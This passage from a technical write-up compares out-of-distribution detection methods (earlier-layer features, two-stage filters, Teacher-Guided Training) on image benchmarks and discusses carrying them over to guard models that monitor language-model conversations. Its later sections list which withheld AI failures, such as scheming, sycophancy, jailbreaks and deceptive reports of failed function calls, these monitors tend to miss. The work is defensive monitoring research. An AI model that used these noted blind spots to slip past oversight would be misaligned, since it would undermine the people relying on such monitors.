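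The novelty detection test repeated DDU's experiment, with ordinary and ambiguous digits as familiar data and clothing as novel data. The last column shows how well prediction entropy separates ambiguous digits from clear ones. Both columns give AUROC.

| Network | Clothing vs. digits | Ambiguous vs. clear digits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, spectral normalization | 0.99 | 0.84 |
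| ResNet-18, earlier layer | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, earlier layer | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The earlier layer matched spectral normalization on clothing, but so did the unmodified ResNet-18, so that comparison is weak evidence that using an earlier layer helps. The VGG-16 result is stronger evidence. VGG-16 has no residual connections, so the theory behind spectral normalization doesn't apply to it, but using an earlier layer removed nearly all the remaining errors.

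On CIFAR-10, Jimenez and Katzfuss measured the quality of ordinary predictions but not novelty detection. With the earlier layer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the original network and 2.2 with spectral normalization. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. The smaller gap may come from the new linear classifier, which includes its own estimate of uncertainty, rather than from the earlier layer.

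The within-class share is also a doubtful sign of whether a layer can detect novelty, because it describes only familiar inputs. Yang and colleagues' eight ResNet-50 networks allow a rough test of this at the final feature layer. Three had a share above 0.2 (yoga poses, waste and rocks), and their out-of-domain FPR@95 with Mahalanobis distance averaged 30.4%, worse than the 17.7% average for the five networks below 0.2. The yoga network had a share of 0.65, well above the threshold, although its features varied in only about 4.5 directions. These datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that a high share is harmful, but it does show that a share above 0.2 doesn't guarantee good detection.

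Other studies disagree about how useful earlier layers are. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that some hidden layers detect novel data better than the final layer does, depending on how the novel data differ from the familiar data. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of seven kinds of pretrained vision model, with ImageNet as the familiar data, and found that a single earlier layer rarely beat the last one.

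Combining layers worked better, at least for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For one version of CLIP, averaging the scores of selected layers cut the average FPR@95 from 45.6% to 29.0%, but gains were smaller or less reliable in most of the other models. Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed each earlier layer's features through the part of the model that normally processes the last layer's features, and that part may not suit earlier layers. Jimenez and Katzfuss fit a new detector to the chosen layer, so their method could find information that Meza De la Jara and colleagues' test missed.

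### Compute, retraining and data

| | Two-stage filter | Teacher-Guided Training | Earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the classifier | No | Yes | No |
| Extra cost during training | One pass of the training data through the frozen network | A teacher pass for every training image, plus the small network h | A few passes to choose a layer and fit the detector |
| Extra cost for each new input | A pass through the frozen network and a neighbor search | None beyond the detector | Compression and the detector |
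| Other requirements | A broad pretrained network and stored features | A broad pretrained network, preferably of a different design | Labeled training and validation data |

None of the methods needs examples of the novelty it is meant to detect. Using an earlier layer is the easiest to try on an existing classifier. Jimenez and Katzfuss made two passes through the training data for each mean and covariance they estimated, but found that a subset of the data was enough.

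The two-stage filter has the best out-of-domain results but takes the most compute to run. Teacher-Guided Training uses its extra compute during training, which suits a service that screens a lot of traffic, but it is the only one of the three methods that can make the classifier itself less accurate.

### Which methods could work on a guard model

Using an earlier layer would be the easiest approach to carry over to guard models. Feng and colleagues took their Mahalanobis features from the guard model's last hidden layer. They could repeat the test at every other layer, training only the detectors, and choose a layer using only the "safe" and "unsafe" labels they already have. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) already applies a Mahalanobis detector to the second-to-last layer of a language-model guardrail, averaging the features over all tokens.

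There is some evidence that middle layers contain useful information about harm. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) tested four families of language model, and in all of them the best layers for detecting harmful prompts lay between 25% and 80% of the way through the model. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on kinds of harm withheld from training. However, prompt length may confound such results. In one of the study's tests on a Llama model, a classifier that used only prompt length reached 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the score under study.

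A two-stage filter would need little extra memory for a guard model trained with LoRA, because switching off the added weights restores the pretrained model. A developer wouldn't have to load a second model, but each conversation would need a second pass. Frozen text features have the same strength as frozen image features. They detect different kinds of text well but new topics poorly. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) compares pretrained and fine-tuned RoBERTa in the same way.

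But the filter's threshold would have to be higher. At the 99th percentile, the filter flags about 1% of familiar conversations, which is the whole allowance for false alarms in MOOD. A threshold at the 99.9th percentile would leave most of that allowance for the guard model, but in the image tests, this change raised the average out-of-domain FPR@95 of the filter with nearest neighbors from 2.5% to 7.7%.

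A filter that uses the 50th-nearest neighbor would also need more examples to accept harmless but unfamiliar conversations. Twenty Swahili examples fixed most of the false alarms from MOOD's Mahalanobis detector, but they would make little difference to this filter, because a Swahili conversation's 50th-nearest neighbor would still be in English. Using a nearer neighbor would help, but it would also make the filter more sensitive to individual outliers in the training data.

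Teacher-Guided Training looks less promising when the teacher is the pretrained model that the guard model started from. That is the most convenient choice, but the two models share a design and starting weights, and the gains on images were small in that setup. A language model from another family would be closer to the case that worked. With only two labels, the method would also remove just one direction from the teacher's features, so the guard model would have to predict almost everything else the teacher represents about a conversation, most of it irrelevant to safety.

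### The withheld failures that stay hard

Feng and colleagues divide their seven withheld types of misbehavior into two groups. Four types (jailbreaks, insecure code and both kinds of function-calling deception) have unusual prompts. The other three (scheming, sycophancy and controlling behavior) are unusual responses to prompts like those in the training data. This second group resembles in-domain novelty, which remained hard for every method above. Even with a teacher network, the best in-domain FPR@95 for a ResNet-50 was 59%.

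The image results therefore suggest that a detector on frozen features should help mainly with unusual prompts, but the MOOD results for Gemma 2 9B do not show this. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate, averaged within each group.

| Monitor | Unusual prompts | Unusual responses |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 12.4% | 56.6% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis on pretrained features | 13.1% | 57.4% |
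| Guard + Mahalanobis on guard features | 19.4% | 63.1% |

Pretrained features added less than a point in either group. A two-stage filter might do better, because it has its own threshold and doesn't depend on the weight λ, which Feng and colleagues chose using known failures. But their grouping may also hide how familiar some of the unusual prompts are. MOOD's ordinary safe conversations include function calls, so a false report of a failed call differs from familiar data mainly in a few words of the reply. For a detector, that is a subtle difference, more like an unfamiliar tissue type than a handwritten digit.

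Flattery and manipulation share features with the harmful replies in the training data, so the guard model can catch many of them without any sign that they are novel. Its higher recall on unusual responses therefore doesn't mean they are easy for an OOD detector to flag either.

By contrast, a filter might flag insecure code simply because it is code, if the familiar conversations contain little code. It would then flag secure code just as often. If a developer added secure code to the stored examples to prevent these false alarms, the filter would probably stop flagging insecure code too.
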